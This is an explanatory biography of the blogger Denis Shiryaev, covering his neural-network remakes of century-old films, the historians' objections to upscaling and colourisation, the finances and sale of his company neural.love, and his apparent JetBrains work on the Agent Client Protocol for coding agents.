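# Denis Shiryaev (Denis Sexy IT): his work in technology and media

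## Who is Denis Shiryaev, and what is Denis Sexy IT?

Denis Shiryaev is a Russian-speaking product manager and technology blogger. He writes Denis Sexy IT, a blog and Telegram channel (a one-way feed to subscribers on the messaging app) about technology and AI. He became known abroad in 2020 for remaking century-old films with neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. He later ran neural.love, a company that grew out of the films. In 2025 and 2026, a product manager of the same name appears at JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

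PetaPixel's *YouTuber Used AI to Upscale a Classic 1896 Short Film to 4K* (2020) and the Indian news site Scroll.in called Shiryaev a YouTuber, while the Italian photography magazine Fotocult called him a programmer. He describes himself as "a long-time ML-enthusiast and Product Manager", where ML is machine learning, the field that includes neural networks. His own description probably fits best because, according to PetaPixel, he made the new version of the 1896 film with AI technology that was already publicly available, so his contribution was choosing and combining tools more than inventing them.

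### Career

The dates that can be fixed are few:

- 25 March 2015: Shiryaev joined Product Hunt, a website where people launch new products and other users vote on them.
- February 2020: the press picked up his version of the Lumière brothers' film of a train arriving at La Ciotat.
- 2021: Fotocult, looking back at the train film as last year's news, called him the chief executive of neural.love.
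- January 2024: he listed LittleStory.io on Product Hunt. It makes bedtime stories with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and so is a product of generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, sound or video.
- March 2024: neural.love followed in the same list of his products.
- 28 April 2026: Shiryaev (2026), in *Our 2026 Direction*, set out JetBrains' plans for AI in its programming tools.

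It is reasonable to think that the JetBrains author in the last entry is the same man, because the name and profession match, but no public statement linking that author to neural.love has turned up.

The only source for Shiryaev's working life before 2020 is Shiryaev himself. On his Product Hunt profile, he claims "10+ years of experience and a portfolio of successful products", but names no employer or job title from those years. It is also unclear which ten years he means. He is listed there as CEO of neural.love, so he must have written or revised the profile after the company began. Ten years would start in 2010 if counted back from 2020, or in 2014 if counted back from 2024, when he last listed a product. Both products on his list date from 2024, so they don't show what was in the earlier portfolio. He has had an account on the site, which is for product makers, since 2015, five years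 before the films, though anyone can open one.

Denis Shiryaev is a different person from Denis Shiriaev (spelled with an "i"), a solutions architect who joined Product Hunt in January 2026 and claims more than twenty years in IT. His software career doesn't account for the gap in Shiryaev's.

### The channel and its English edition

Denis Sexy IT also covers subjects other than AI. In one Russian post, which another channel had shared by September 2023, Shiryaev retold a study of fish markets in the Indian state of Kerala. Mobile phone towers reached different parts of the state at different times between 1997 and 2000, and the researchers had daily fish prices from before and after. Before the towers, the price of a kilogram swung by about ten rupees in a day and sometimes fell to zero, because fish spoiled before anyone bought it. Two weeks after a region got coverage, the price swings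 and the waste had almost stopped. Once the whole state had coverage, prices across it moved together.

Shiryaev introduced the study as something cool that he had stumbled on. He explained why the data were unusual, linked to the research and added a chart of the prices. He also addressed whether enough people owned phones for the towers to matter. People bought them quickly, he wrote, and the study took this into account. He concluded that efficient transmission of information makes markets efficient, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one trade in one state. The events were about two decades old when the post circulated, so recency was evidently not his only test for what to publish, though one post can't establish what mix of material he usually published.

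The English edition, for readers who did not know Russian, used the same name with a British flag added. Shiryaev also used the technology he covered. In one example from the English edition, he found the Instagram account of Evgeny Schwenk, an artist from the Siberian city of Tomsk who redraws characters from Soviet cartoons as if they were real people. Shiryaev put the drawings through a neural.love network, which made them even more realistic, and then retouched them in Photoshop, mostly to fix the hats. He thought his best result was Karlsson-on-the-Roof, the flying man from Astrid Lindgren's children's books.

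Gradient Dude, a computer-vision researcher's channel, reposted the pictures in July 2021 or earlier. The repost comes before an item on OpenAI closing its robotics team, which was news that month. Shiryaev's original may be somewhat older.

In a few lines, the post introduced an artist, reported an experiment and advertised its author's company. Shiryaev credited Schwenk and admitted to the Photoshop work, so a reader would not have mistaken the pictures for unedited machine output. He did not explain how the network had learned what a realistic face looks like, or how far it had departed from Schwenk's drawing. The demonstration was an odd fit for Gradient Dude, which reposted it. Gradient Dude otherwise consisted largely of summaries of research papers, and its description promised "the real meat" instead of the fluff in other feeds. The repost is evidence that at least one specialist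 enjoyed Shiryaev's experiments, but it doesn't amount to a technical endorsement.

The English-language account @literallydenis may be a third outlet, but its link to Shiryaev and its purpose are unconfirmed. hunted.space, a site that compiles statistics on Product Hunt users, gives his X handle as @Dostoevskiy, though the listing may predate a change of handle. The record also lacks the year Denis Sexy IT began and dated subscriber numbers for it.

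### What he has said about AI

According to JetBrains' *Our 2026 Direction* (2026), the most recent statement under his name, AI was already producing a lot of code by April 2026, but someone still has to read that code before it becomes part of a product, and someone has to take responsibility for it. Agents, the AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, can speed up the work, "but they can't carry the risk for you".

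This is an argument about accountability, and it could hold even if the agents improved greatly. A company whose software fails will need a person to answer for the failure, however good the program that wrote it. But the argument doesn't address how many programmers an employer will need once their main task is to review, which is the question that worries many of them. The post rejects "developer-replacement narratives" as a basis for designing products, but that is not a prediction that developers will keep their jobs. JetBrains also has a commercial reason to stress reading and correcting code, because it sells the programs in which developers do both.

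Most of the post is written as "we", on behalf of the company. The author switches to "I" once, to complain that many AI-driven ways of working are "just hype", and singles out the Ralph loop, a technique in which a coding agent runs repeatedly on the same instructions. The author proposes judging a method by whether people still use it on real projects weeks later. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but a slow one, since the author also writes that the best model may lose its place within a month.

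His tone about media has depended on what he was presenting. In a 2024 sales pitch on Product Hunt, he promoted LittleStory as a source of safe stories that help children overcome fears, teach them habits and explain science to them. He offered no evidence for these benefits.

He was more doubtful in 2020 about adding colour to old films. *Blog Post #5*, on a student blog hosted by the City University of New York, reproduces his description of a film of New York in 1911. He wrote that he was "still unsure" about colourising it and had tried it because so many subscribers asked. He warned viewers of his version of Tokyo footage from 1913 to 1915 that the colours were fake, were there for ambience, and "do not represent historical data".

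Inverse's *With AI this YouTuber is giving us a colorful glimpse* quoted the Tokyo warning and advised people who do such work to consult historians and archivists about the places and people on screen. The advice is compatible with the warning but more demanding. A warning not to trust the colours protects only the viewers who read it, and it can't make the colours more accurate.

These older remarks don't show whether Shiryaev would still draw the line there, or what he now thinks about media and trust. Generative AI has changed a great deal since 2020, and the record of what he wrote about it on Denis Sexy IT in 2025 and 2026 is incomplete.

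## How did he make century-old films look modern?

Shiryaev ran old films through several neural networks in turn. One enlarged each picture, another generated new frames between the existing ones, and for some films a third added colour. The method first drew wide attention in February 2020, when he remade *L'Arrivée d'un train en gare de La Ciotat*, a 50-second silent film by Auguste and Louis Lumière of a steam train pulling into a station in the south of France.

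The new version appeared on YouTube and the discussion site Reddit on 2 or 3 February and had more than 1.1 million YouTube views in less than a week. TNW's *AI developer upscales famous 1895 train scene to 4K* (2020), published on 5 February, could only guess which neural networks he had used, and the site was still trying to reach him. A day later, Smith (2020) named the two main tools, Gigapixel AI and DAIN, in *Using neural networks to "upscale" old films*.

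The film Shiryaev worked on was probably made later than the one the Lumières first showed in January 1896, although press reports generally treated the two as the same. The brothers' company filmed a train at this station three times. According to Schmalstieg's *Arrivée d'un train à La Ciotat* (2017), the film historians Michelle Aubert and Jean-Claude Seguin dated one version to early 1896, because a French magazine printed 32 stills from it that March, and the version in the Lumières' sales catalogue to the summer of 1897, judging by the age of the children in it. Nearly every copy online is the 1897 film, which opens with a man pulling a luggage cart out of the frame to the right, according to Moviegoings' *Film History Essentials* (2023).

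The mix-up spoiled at least one before-and-after comparison. The History Blog's *Lumière's train in 4K* showed a scratched "original" beside Shiryaev's version, and commenters pointed out that the background and the people on the platform differed between the two.

### The copy he started from

The networks' contribution to the sharpness depends on how sharp the film already was when Shiryaev got it, and reports disagree about that. Scroll.in describes his source as a 720p video, which has 720 rows of pixels. TechSpot's *YouTuber uses neural networks to upscale 1896 short film* gives the original as 640 by 480 pixels at 20 frames a second. Silent London's *Train in vain* (2020), a post on a silent-film blog, identifies the source as a professional restoration in 4K, the resolution of a modern high-end television, from a box set of Lumière films. New Atlas' *Iconic short film upscaled to 4K/60p,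 with impressive results* reports that he started from a copy he found online.

Most of this is consistent if he used a 720p online copy of the 4K restoration. The History Blog also describes his source as already restored and free of stains and scratches. TechSpot's figures are the exception and may belong to one of the other copies in circulation.

If so, human restorers had removed the damage before Shiryaev ran the film through his networks. They had also produced a 4K version whose detail came from the film itself, so he was trying to regain by upscaling a resolution that the box set already offered. Silent London called the difference between the two versions "negligible", apart from his soundtrack and cropping. People who knew the film only from worn copies were probably admiring the restorers' work as much as his.

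Shiryaev stresses the quality of the source footage. In *How to restore and enhance 100 year old movie with AI*, a tutorial for neural.love, he explains that "AI needs details to work with" and gives a 1915 film of Theodore Roosevelt as an example of footage too poor for the networks to restore.

### Upscaling with Gigapixel AI

Upscaling raises the resolution of an image by estimating pixels that the source does not contain. A full 720p frame has 921,600 pixels and a 4K frame has 8,294,400, so the program must produce nine pixels for every one it receives.

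Televisions have done a simple version of this for years. Engadget's *How AI helped upscale an antique 1896 film to 4K* explains that the crudest method copies the colour of the nearest pixel, which leaves jagged edges. A better one, bicubic interpolation, uses the 16 nearest pixels and gives accurate colour but a blurry picture. Both methods apply the same formula whatever the picture shows.

Gigapixel AI, a commercial program from Topaz Labs, can enlarge a picture by as much as 600%. It estimates the missing detail from patterns it learned in training, which used millions of photos, according to Smith. It can therefore add a crisp edge or skin texture where bicubic interpolation would leave a blur. The added texture is a guess based on what usually appears in such a place, so the real passenger may have looked different. One New Atlas reader complained that the faces in the finished film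 looked "airbrushed and plastic". Topaz's algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check which kinds of photos influenced its results.

### Frame interpolation with DAIN

Frame interpolation creates new frames between existing ones so that movement looks smoother. Many televisions have a motion-smoothing setting that does the same thing. Shiryaev used DAIN (Depth-Aware Video Frame Interpolation). Researchers, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had released the method and its code the year before.

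DAIN takes two neighbouring frames and estimates how each part of the picture moves between them and how far each part is from the camera (Bao, Lai and colleagues, 2019, *Depth-Aware Video Frame Interpolation*). To draw a frame halfway between the two, it shifts both frames halfway along that movement. A final network then blends the shifted frames and sharpens the result.

DAIN uses the distance estimates when two estimated movements lead to the same spot in the new frame, as when a passenger walks in front of the train. It weights each movement by one divided by the object's distance, because a plain average would match neither the passenger nor the train. If the passenger is 2 units away and the train is 10, the weights are 0.5 and 0.1, so the passenger's movement counts for five sixths of the total. Where no movement leads to a spot, DAIN uses the average of the movements around it.

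Bao and colleagues trained the network on 51,312 clips of three consecutive frames each. They gave it the first and third frames, had it predict the middle one, and adjusted it according to how far the prediction was from the real frame. The distance estimates helped only a little, lowering the average error on one standard test from 2.10 to 2.04. The test clips include the real middle frame for comparison, but nobody can know what the camera would have recorded between two exposures of La Ciotat.

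At 60 frames a second, 50 seconds of video needs 3,000 frames. If the Lumières shot the film at about 16 frames a second, the original has about 800, and the other 2,200, or roughly 73%, are synthetic. The shooting speed is an assumption because operators cranked these cameras by hand. In his tutorial, Shiryaev gives 14 to 18 frames a second as the usual range a century ago, which would put the synthetic share between 70% and 77%.

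The film's physical length supports the middle of that range. The German film database Filmportal lists *L'Arrivée d'un train en gare de La Ciotat* as 15 metres long. Each frame of 35mm film is about 19 millimetres long, so 15 metres hold about 790 frames. Live Science's *'Time travel' to the 1890s in AI-remastered silent movies* also gives 16 frames a second for a New York street scene shot by a different filmmaker in 1896.

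The 73% assumes that Shiryaev kept every filmed frame, and even those went through Gigapixel. Across both steps, the footage goes from 800 frames at 720p to 3,000 frames at 4K, so the original has about 3% as many pixels as the result. Software had to estimate the other 97%, but most of those estimates are easy because neighbouring pixels and neighbouring frames look much alike.

The faults showed in the difficult cases. Chris Schodt, Engadget's video producer, noticed that the moving train rippled and that pedestrians melted into one another. He thought the film looked great at the size of a YouTube window. At full screen, foreground objects still looked fairly good to him, but at the edges of things and in the background "the seams come apart a bit". PetaPixel also noticed strange artefacts, along with a smoothing that it considered typical of interpolation on this scale. Bao and colleagues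 had named large movements, and objects that pass in front of one another, as the main causes of poor interpolation, and a train rushing past a crowded platform involves a lot of both.

Smooth movement may have done more than sharpness to make the film look modern. Shiryaev writes in his tutorial that motion smoothing gave him the strongest "time travel" effect he had ever achieved, and that people in old documentaries looked much more realistic at 60 frames a second.

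### Sound and colour

The Lumières' film is silent, so the station noise in the new version is made up. Silent London called it "entirely ersatz". Shiryaev also cropped the top and bottom of the picture, so his version shows less of the scene than the restoration does.

A further version had colour, added with DeOldify, a free program by the developer Jason Antic that estimates a colour for every part of a black-and-white image. DeOldify is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. IFLScience's *Colorized footage of 1911 New York needs to be seen* calls them the generator, which proposes the colours, and the critic, which judges how convincing they are.

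According to Inverse's *This 4K, 60 FPS, AI-enhanced video from 1896 is absolutely mind-blowing*, programs of this type typically learn from millions of images, in which leaves are nearly always green and the sky is blue. This doesn't help much with a coat or a dress, because a red one and a green one can look the same grey on film. The colours may look natural but still be wrong, as Shiryaev warned viewers of his later films.

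It isn't certain who coloured the train. Silent London credits another YouTuber, but Smith, Scroll.in and The History Blog all credit Shiryaev, so he is more likely to have done it. New Atlas reports that he thanked DeOldify's developers, along with the makers of DAIN, Topaz AI, ESRGAN, Waifu2x, Anime 4K and others, for making their algorithms publicly available. That list is more a generous acknowledgement than a record of the tools he used on this film.

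### New York in 1911

Shiryaev's next success came about three weeks later, with eight minutes of street scenes that a Swedish company, Svenska Biografteatern, had shot in New York in 1911. Another YouTuber, Guy Jones, had already slowed the footage to a natural speed, according to Open Culture's *A Trip Through New York City in 1911* (2020).

He chose the film because it was popular. In an interview for Bored Panda's *See Upscaled, Colorized Footage Of New York City In 1911*, he said his "grow hack" was to look up popular black-and-white footage on YouTube, sort it by views and remove everything that wasn't a documentary.

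The method had changed since the train. He told Bored Panda that he first steadied some of the footage by hand in After Effects, a program for editing video effects, and then passed it through four networks:

1. The first cleaned up digital artefacts, the flaws that compression and copying leave in a video file.
2. DeOldify added the colour.
3. A customised version of DAIN raised the frame rate.
4. A customised version of ESRGAN, which he had trained on his own dataset, raised the resolution.

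This order reduces computation because DeOldify colours only the filmed frames and DAIN works on small pictures. But a wrong colour in a filmed frame spreads to the synthetic frames on either side of it.

Shiryaev upscaled the 109-year-old film with ESRGAN instead of Gigapixel, which he had used for the train film. PetaPixel's *Using AI to Colorize and Upscale a 109-Year-Old Video* (2020) assumed that he had used Gigapixel again, but his own video description, reproduced in *Blog Post #5*, lists ESRGAN with "custom weight", meaning that he had changed the values a network learns in training. Wang, Yu and colleagues had published both the method and the code in *ESRGAN* (2018), so anyone could retrain it, unlike Gigapixel.

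ESRGAN takes a single low-resolution image and produces one four times as wide and four times as high. Like DeOldify, it is a GAN. *How Real is Real* (2022) explains that ESRGAN's second network estimates which of two pictures is more realistic, rather than just labelling a picture real or fake. This pushes the first network towards convincing texture, which may differ from the texture that was there. *How Real is Real* also notes that the original ESRGAN was not meant for real-world pictures, whose flaws are messier than those of test images. That would be a good reason to retrain it for old film, though Shiryaev didn't tell Bored Panda what his dataset contained.

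For the train film, he had mostly combined other people's tools. By the New York film he was also modifying them, which takes more skill, although the basic designs were still other people's work.

Shiryaev told Bored Panda that the work took four days. *History in Hi Res*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, says he spent five days running the film through the networks. Eight minutes at 60 frames a second is 28,800 frames, nearly ten times as many as the train film needed. The sound again came from elsewhere, and several commenters thought they recognised the horses' whinnying from the video game *Age of Empires II*.

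PetaPixel found the result surprisingly good if viewers didn't look too closely. Its biggest disappointment was the colour, which it considered acceptable in some parts and "abysmal" in others.

### The Lumière montage of 2021

In January 2021 Shiryaev released a montage of Lumière films that had taken him months. TNW's *Watch this amazing AI-enhanced montage of Lumière films* (2021) reports that he began by removing duplicate frames with an algorithm from neural.love. He then steadied the picture, reduced noise and repaired some of the damage before upscaling the films to 4K and raising them to 60 frames a second. He also added colour and sound, and used another GAN to add detail to the faces.

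The smoothness of the finished film depends on removing duplicate frames. Old films ran at fewer frames a second than modern video, and people who digitise them often fill the gap by repeating frames. Shiryaev's tutorial shows a film with 20 real frames a second stored in a file that plays 30, so ten frames in every second are copies. There is no movement between a frame and its copy, so an interpolation network given the two produces another still frame. The people on screen would stop briefly ten times a second, however good the network was. Once the copies are removed, each pair of frames shows a real movement for the network to divide up.

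The tutorial describes a similar problem with resolution. Someone may have enlarged an old film before putting it online, which adds pixels and blur but no detail, and upscaling networks handle blur badly. Shiryaev therefore shrinks the footage until the edges of objects look clear before enlarging it with a network. He judged this by eye and called it the most "unscientific" part of his method. neural.love later released a free program that estimates a video's original resolution, though he says it is still imperfect.

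The tools are from an earlier generation, and Shiryaev notes in his tutorial that DeOldify's developer no longer maintains it. In newer research, single generative models replace the chain of separate programs. *OmniVR* (2026), for example, restores the picture, colour and sound of archival footage together.

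## What is neural.love, and why did historians object to its films?

neural.love is a website that sells AI tools for repairing, enlarging and generating pictures and video. Shiryaev co-founded the company behind it and became its chief executive. In neural.love's *neural love is for sale*, a notice from March or April 2026, the company dates its business to 2020, the year of the train film, without giving a month. By that October it had clients, and a colleague of Shiryaev's, Elizabeth Peck, was speaking for it in the press.

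Shiryaev calls himself "CEO and Co-Founder" in his tutorial, so he had at least one partner, but no reliable source names the other founders. Press reports describe Peck only as a colleague. Grunge's *Why Historians Hate People Upscaling Film* places the company in Gdansk, Poland. The 2026 notice cites an extract from the Estonian business registry, so the company is probably registered in Estonia, though it could still have an office in Gdansk.

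### Film clients and the YouTube channel

neural.love cleaned up, steadied, upscaled and colourised historic film and photographs for clients. Potoroaca, in *Historians are rejecting the work of YouTubers that upscale old video footage*, called Shiryaev's YouTube channel "merely a showcase" for the company. It was a cheap way to advertise, because anyone with an archive of old film could see what the company might do with it.

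He says neural.love restored the black-and-white part of a Super Bowl advertisement, the most prominent job he mentions. He doesn't name the advertiser or the year.

The company made little money from its fame at first. By its own account, which cites public filings, its revenue in 2020 was €26,133, hardly enough to pay one employee.

### The dispute of October 2020

In October 2020 Wired reported that historians wanted people to stop upscaling and colourising old footage. Shiryaev's channel was at the centre of the controversy.

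Emily Mark-FitzGerald, an associate professor at University College Dublin's School of Art History and Cultural Policy, told Wired that colourisation leads viewers to treat a photograph as "a kind of uncomplicated window onto the past". Historians who use a film as evidence keep in mind that somebody chose where to point the camera and when to start it, and that the equipment limited what it could record. If footage of a street from 1911 looks as though someone filmed it last week, viewers have less reason to think about who filmed it and why.

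Peck described very nearly the effect that worried Mark-FitzGerald, but disagreed that it was bad. In DIYPhotography's *Historians upset over upscaling of old footage*, Peck reports that clients and YouTube commenters consistently praised the films for bringing them closer to real life.

Neither side offered much evidence about how much harm the feeling does. In *it almost feels like time travel* (2020), a MetaFilter forum discussion of the Wired article, a reader complained that the historians had described how colour changes people's feelings about an image without pointing to any research. Peck's evidence was no better, because people who comment on a channel mostly chose to watch it.

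Luke McKernan, lead curator of news and moving images at the British Library, called colourisation "a nonsense" that "increases the gap between now and then". PetaPixel's *Stop Upscaling and Colorizing Photos and Videos, Historians Say* reports that he was talking about Peter Jackson's 2018 documentary *They Shall Not Grow Old*, which colourises First World War footage, though Grunge describes the historians as commenting directly on neural.love's work.

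The difference matters because Jackson took far more care over his colours. One MetaFilter reader, recalling a BBC programme about the making of the film, said that Jackson's huge collection of wartime objects let his team match the colours of real uniforms, and that they recorded period weapons for the gunshots. A neural network colouring a crowd in Tokyo has no comparable objects to match.

McKernan's main concern was probably that a film remade to modern taste hides how differently people once recorded their world. It can't have been accuracy if he rejected even Jackson's colours. Another reader made the good counterpoint that newsreels were the latest technology to their first audiences and probably had a visceral impact. So a version that startles people today may be closer to that experience than a jerky grey one.

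The networks' mistakes do give McKernan some support. According to the same discussion, a colourising network trained on modern photographs tends to put people in blue jeans, an error that makes the people of a century ago look more like people today than they did.

#### Restoration and enhancement

Peck told the critics that neural.love explained to its clients which part of a job was restoration and which was enhancement. Restoration removes damage from a film, while enhancement adds something the film never contained, such as colour or extra frames. Potoroaca reports that the company regarded the removal of noise and imperfections as "returning the film to its original state".

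This is a fair description of removing a scratch, which wasn't there when the film was shot, but it is less accurate for flicker and noise. Shiryaev explains in his tutorial that flicker came from mechanical problems in the camera, which gave each frame a different amount of light, and that each camera and film had its own pattern of noise. Both flaws can therefore date from the original filming, and removing them then makes the film cleaner than it was when new.

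*Reanimating the Archive* (2025), a paper about an AI-restored film on a Chinese video site, raises the related question of whether footage without its scratches, flicker and grain is still the same historical document. KnowTechie classes even the removal of scratches and dust as enhancement, because the network has to estimate what belongs in their place. That seems too strict. Human restorers also have to fill gaps, so much conventional restoration would count as enhancement too.

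The historians objected mainly to colour and smoother movement, which both count as enhancement under Peck's distinction. The distinction helps clients understand what they are buying, but it gives historians no reason to approve of enhancement. Shiryaev used the words more loosely than Peck did. In his tutorial he calls his well-known old films "restorations", although he had added frames to them and often colour.

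#### The notice on the Tokyo film

Shiryaev's own safeguard was to warn viewers, for example that the colours in the Tokyo film were fake. Besides adding colour, he had removed noise from that film, raised its resolution and interpolated it to 60 frames a second.

The wording that Inverse quotes from the notice discloses only that the colours are synthetic. The added frames and detail are synthetic too, and they are harder to spot. Sound is also missing from the debate. One MetaFilter reader was amazed that the Wired article didn't mention it, because the invented sounds of horses, voices and streetcar whistles do so much to make films like these feel real.

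The notice could also get lost. If Shiryaev put it in the video's description, as he did with his remarks on the New York film, anyone who copied the clip to another site could leave it out. Potoroaca says someone scrolling through Twitter may not look for the original or realise that the film isn't meant to be accurate.

This had already happened with still pictures. A passage from the Wired article, quoted on MetaFilter, describes an academic whose students had unknowingly included falsely colourised images in their essays. Nothing connects those images to Shiryaev, but the students missed the false colour even though people writing essays have more reason than most to check a picture.

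MetaFilter readers pointed out that commercial colourists once painted photographs by hand with watercolours, and that before colour photography existed, everyone could tell the colour had been added. Now that colour is normal, a casual viewer can't tell from the colour alone that it was added.

A label inside the picture would survive copying better than one beside it. According to one reader, Jackson instead framed his reconstructions with plain restored footage so that the audience could see what he had changed.

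The films' defenders also argue that the original survives unchanged. One compared the films to a reconstruction of a building in Pompeii, which gives people a better idea of life there. The surviving original fully answers the fear that the historical record will be lost, but it is less help to viewers who only ever see the new version. Even those who look for the original may find the wrong one, as a history blog did when it compared Shiryaev's train film with a different Lumière film. The argument is much stronger when the maker of the new version shows the original alongside it.

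### From old films to generated images

neural.love also offered its film tools to the public as an online service. A customer uploads a video and chooses from a list of filters: upscaling to 4K, 60 frames a second, facial restoration, colourisation, and a slowdown for footage that runs too fast. In Shiryaev's example, a preview was ready after about 20 minutes. The programs run on Amazon's servers, so the customer doesn't need a powerful computer.

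Shiryaev's tutorial lists free and commercial alternatives to neural.love, including DAIN, DeOldify and a $200 video program from Topaz. He says that neural.love's own algorithms are available nowhere else, but convenience was probably the main attraction for many customers.

The company had also planned to sell a flicker-removal plugin for much less than the existing ones, which cost $59 and $149. By 2024 it had paused all its plugin plans. Shiryaev explained that neural.love was mainly a machine-learning research company and that expanding into any new area was "painful for our small team".

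neural.love had nevertheless expanded into image generation. AOKIstudio's *Neural Love*, a page on a blog about AI tools, dates the company's image generator to September 2022. Stable Diffusion, a free model that turns written descriptions into pictures, had been released only weeks earlier, on 22 August, according to Indiana University Libraries. neural.love may have built its generator on Stable Diffusion, but the timing is the only evidence.

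In December 2023, Shiryaev announced in a list of changes signed "Denis, CEO" that neural.love now offered DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model. He also announced a tool for redrawing photos in another style and an API that let other developers build neural.love's image tools into their own apps. Adding DALL-E 3 was a quick way to improve the generator, but it meant neural.love was reselling a model that customers could get directly from OpenAI.

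Two more specialised products appear on Product Hunt:

- **LittleStory.io** (January 2024) writes bedtime stories in more than 11 languages and can turn the events of a child's day into an educational story. Its legal relationship to neural.love is unclear, and the company's 2026 sale notice doesn't mention it.
- **AI Logo Maker** (probably March 2024) produces 50 logos at once from a description of a company, in any of 18 styles.

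neural.love charged for its tools in credits. The university library's guide, in a copy from April 2024, describes a free plan with five credits, enough for five private AI images or two enhanced portraits. Tools for Humans' *Neural.love review*, in a copy from May 2026, gives a price of $30 a month for 300 credits. That is ten cents a credit, and so ten cents an image if the exchange rate hadn't changed. The reviewer thought this poor value for anyone making images in large numbers, because competitors charged a flat rate.

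MSPoweruser's *Neural Love Review* reports that users had created more than 15 million images, but it's unclear who counted them. The review is undated and contains affiliate links, which typically earn the publisher a commission.

### The company is for sale

In spring 2026 neural.love offered its brand, website, code and other intellectual property to buyers. It described this as "a focus decision" and said that it no longer planned to invest much in the product. The notice includes the company's own figures:

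| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Revenue in 2020 | €26,133 |
| Revenue in 2024 | €456,348 |
| Visitors in the past year | 6.35 million |
| Paying customers since the start | 32,284 |
| Paying customers in the past year | 3,854 |
| Of those, in the United States | 1,624 |

Revenue grew more than seventeenfold in four years, slightly faster than doubling every year. The notice doesn't give profits, costs or 2025 revenue.

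If neural.love gained 32,284 paying customers in a little over six years, it averaged more than 5,000 a year. The latest year's total is about a quarter below that average, so the number of paying customers had fallen from its peak. The site still attracted plenty of visitors, many of them through Google, but only about one in 1,650 paid. Stronger competition could explain the decline, and so could the company's loss of interest in the product.

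There is no public record of a completed sale. By default the sale would exclude "ongoing founder employment". The sale notice doesn't name Shiryaev or anyone else, and his present role is uncertain. He is still listed as chief executive on his Product Hunt profile, but such profiles are often out of date, and the latest dated evidence of his work for neural.love is from 2024.

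## What does he do at JetBrains?

No public page connects the Denis Shiryaev at JetBrains with the founder of neural.love. The founder's Product Hunt profile, *Denis Shiryaev*, lists no job at JetBrains, and the JetBrains posts don't mention neural.love or the old films. The two are probably the same man, but a shared name and profession is weak evidence. A job elsewhere could explain neural.love's decision to sell the business, but so could many other things. The JetBrains work therefore belongs in the founder's biography only provisionally.

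The Shiryaev at JetBrains works on the company's AI tools for programmers, and his posts are mostly about how other companies' AI systems connect to them. Anthropic's undated customer story, *JetBrains pioneers multi-agent IDE experience with Claude Agent*, calls him Group Product Manager. JetBrains' *Agents, Protocols, and Why We’re Not Playing Favorites* (December 2025) is signed "Denis, Head of AI DevTools Ecosystem", and its byline gives Shiryaev's full name. The second title may be a promotion or another description of the same job.

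His start date is unknown. The earliest dated evidence that he worked at JetBrains is from October 2025, when Tessl (2025), an AI software company, quoted him on JetBrains' plans. The latest is the April 2026 post on the direction of JetBrains' products, so whether he still works there is unconfirmed.

### IDEs and coding agents

JetBrains makes IntelliJ IDEA, PyCharm and other integrated development environments (IDEs), programs in which developers write, test and correct code. Unlike a plain text editor, an IDE analyses how the parts of a project fit together. If a developer renames a function, for example, the IDE can update the name everywhere it is used. Anthropic says more than 15 million developers rely on JetBrains' tools.

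Coding agents read and edit files and run commands, while autocomplete only suggests the next few words or lines as the developer types. A user can describe a bug in ordinary language and leave the agent to find the relevant files, change them and test the result.

In April 2025, JetBrains launched its own agent, Junie, which used Anthropic's Claude models. It later added Claude Agent, its first third-party agent, built with the same technology as Anthropic's standalone agent, Claude Code. Shiryaev told Anthropic that Claude Code had "earned broad recognition among professional developers" and that JetBrains was excited to build on it. The quotation comes from an Anthropic advertisement, so it is better evidence that he spoke for the product than of what he did to build it.

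JetBrains (2026) added OpenAI's agent, Codex, to the same chat window that January.

### How the Agent Client Protocol works

JetBrains had good reason to support Claude Agent and Codex individually because they come from large companies. For the many other agents, JetBrains supports the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), an open standard for communication between coding agents and code editors. It develops ACP with Zed, which makes a code editor of the same name.

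Suppose an online shop is charging sales tax twice. With an agent connected through ACP, the repair might go like this:

1. The developer describes the fault in the IDE's AI chat, and the IDE passes the request to the agent.
2. The agent asks to read the files that calculate the price, and the IDE gives it access.
3. The agent proposes an edit. The IDE displays it as a diff, a view that marks which lines the edit would remove and which it would add.
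4. The agent asks to run the shop's tests, and the developer approves or refuses the command.
5. The developer reads the diff and the test results, then keeps the edit, corrects it or throws it away.

The developer has control because the IDE sits in the middle. In its October 2025 announcement, JetBrains promised that "your IDE will mediate access to files, the terminal, and other tools" (the terminal is the window where programmers run commands). Tessl attributes that sentence to Shiryaev, although the announcement is written on behalf of the whole company.

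The promise has a practical limit, because the IDE can only block requests that the agent sends through it. When JetBrains released a test version of its ACP support, it assumed that users had already logged in to the agent's command-line version, which is a program on the developer's own computer. If the agent can also open files directly, the protection depends on how the agent's makers designed it and on the computer's security settings.

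#### Why editors and agents need a standard

Without a standard protocol, the makers of each agent have to connect it separately to each editor, so four editors and ten agents would need 40 connections. If they all use the same protocol, each editor and each agent needs to support it only once, for a total of 14 implementations.

The separate connections were also hard to write. In *Your AI Agent in Any Editor*, a talk at the physics laboratory CERN, JetBrains employee Zhdan (2026) recalled that adding anything to IntelliJ IDEA used to require a complex plugin in Java or Kotlin and knowledge of "obscure APIs". With ACP, developers can write an agent in whichever programming language they prefer and connect it to IntelliJ, Zed, Emacs and Neovim.

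This approach had already worked for the Language Server Protocol, a standard that lets a single program that analyses a programming language serve many editors. Both the December post and JetBrains' test-version announcement present ACP as its equivalent for agents.

The drawback is that a shared protocol covers what most agents and editors have in common, so it may not support a feature that only one agent offers. JetBrains admitted that it was "trading off some tailor-made features" and hoped to bring some of them back. That may help explain why it also offers Claude Agent and Codex as built-in choices.

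#### Shiryaev's part in it

Shiryaev did not invent ACP. In the summer of 2025, JetBrains was moving Junie into its AI chat and wrote its own protocol to do this. It was about to publish the protocol when Zed announced ACP, and the two companies agreed to develop one standard together. JetBrains told this story in its test-version announcement, where it thanked seven people by name, including Shiryaev, Zhdan and Zed's engineer Ben Brandt. The announcement doesn't describe what any of the seven contributed.

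In the December post under his name, Shiryaev writes that "we built ACP because we believe in portable agents", which makes JetBrains sound like the originator. By the company's own account, it joined the protocol after Zed had announced it.

### "We're not picking sides"

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, had just launched AgentHQ, and users were asking Shiryaev whether JetBrains would now drop ACP. He wrote the December post to answer them.

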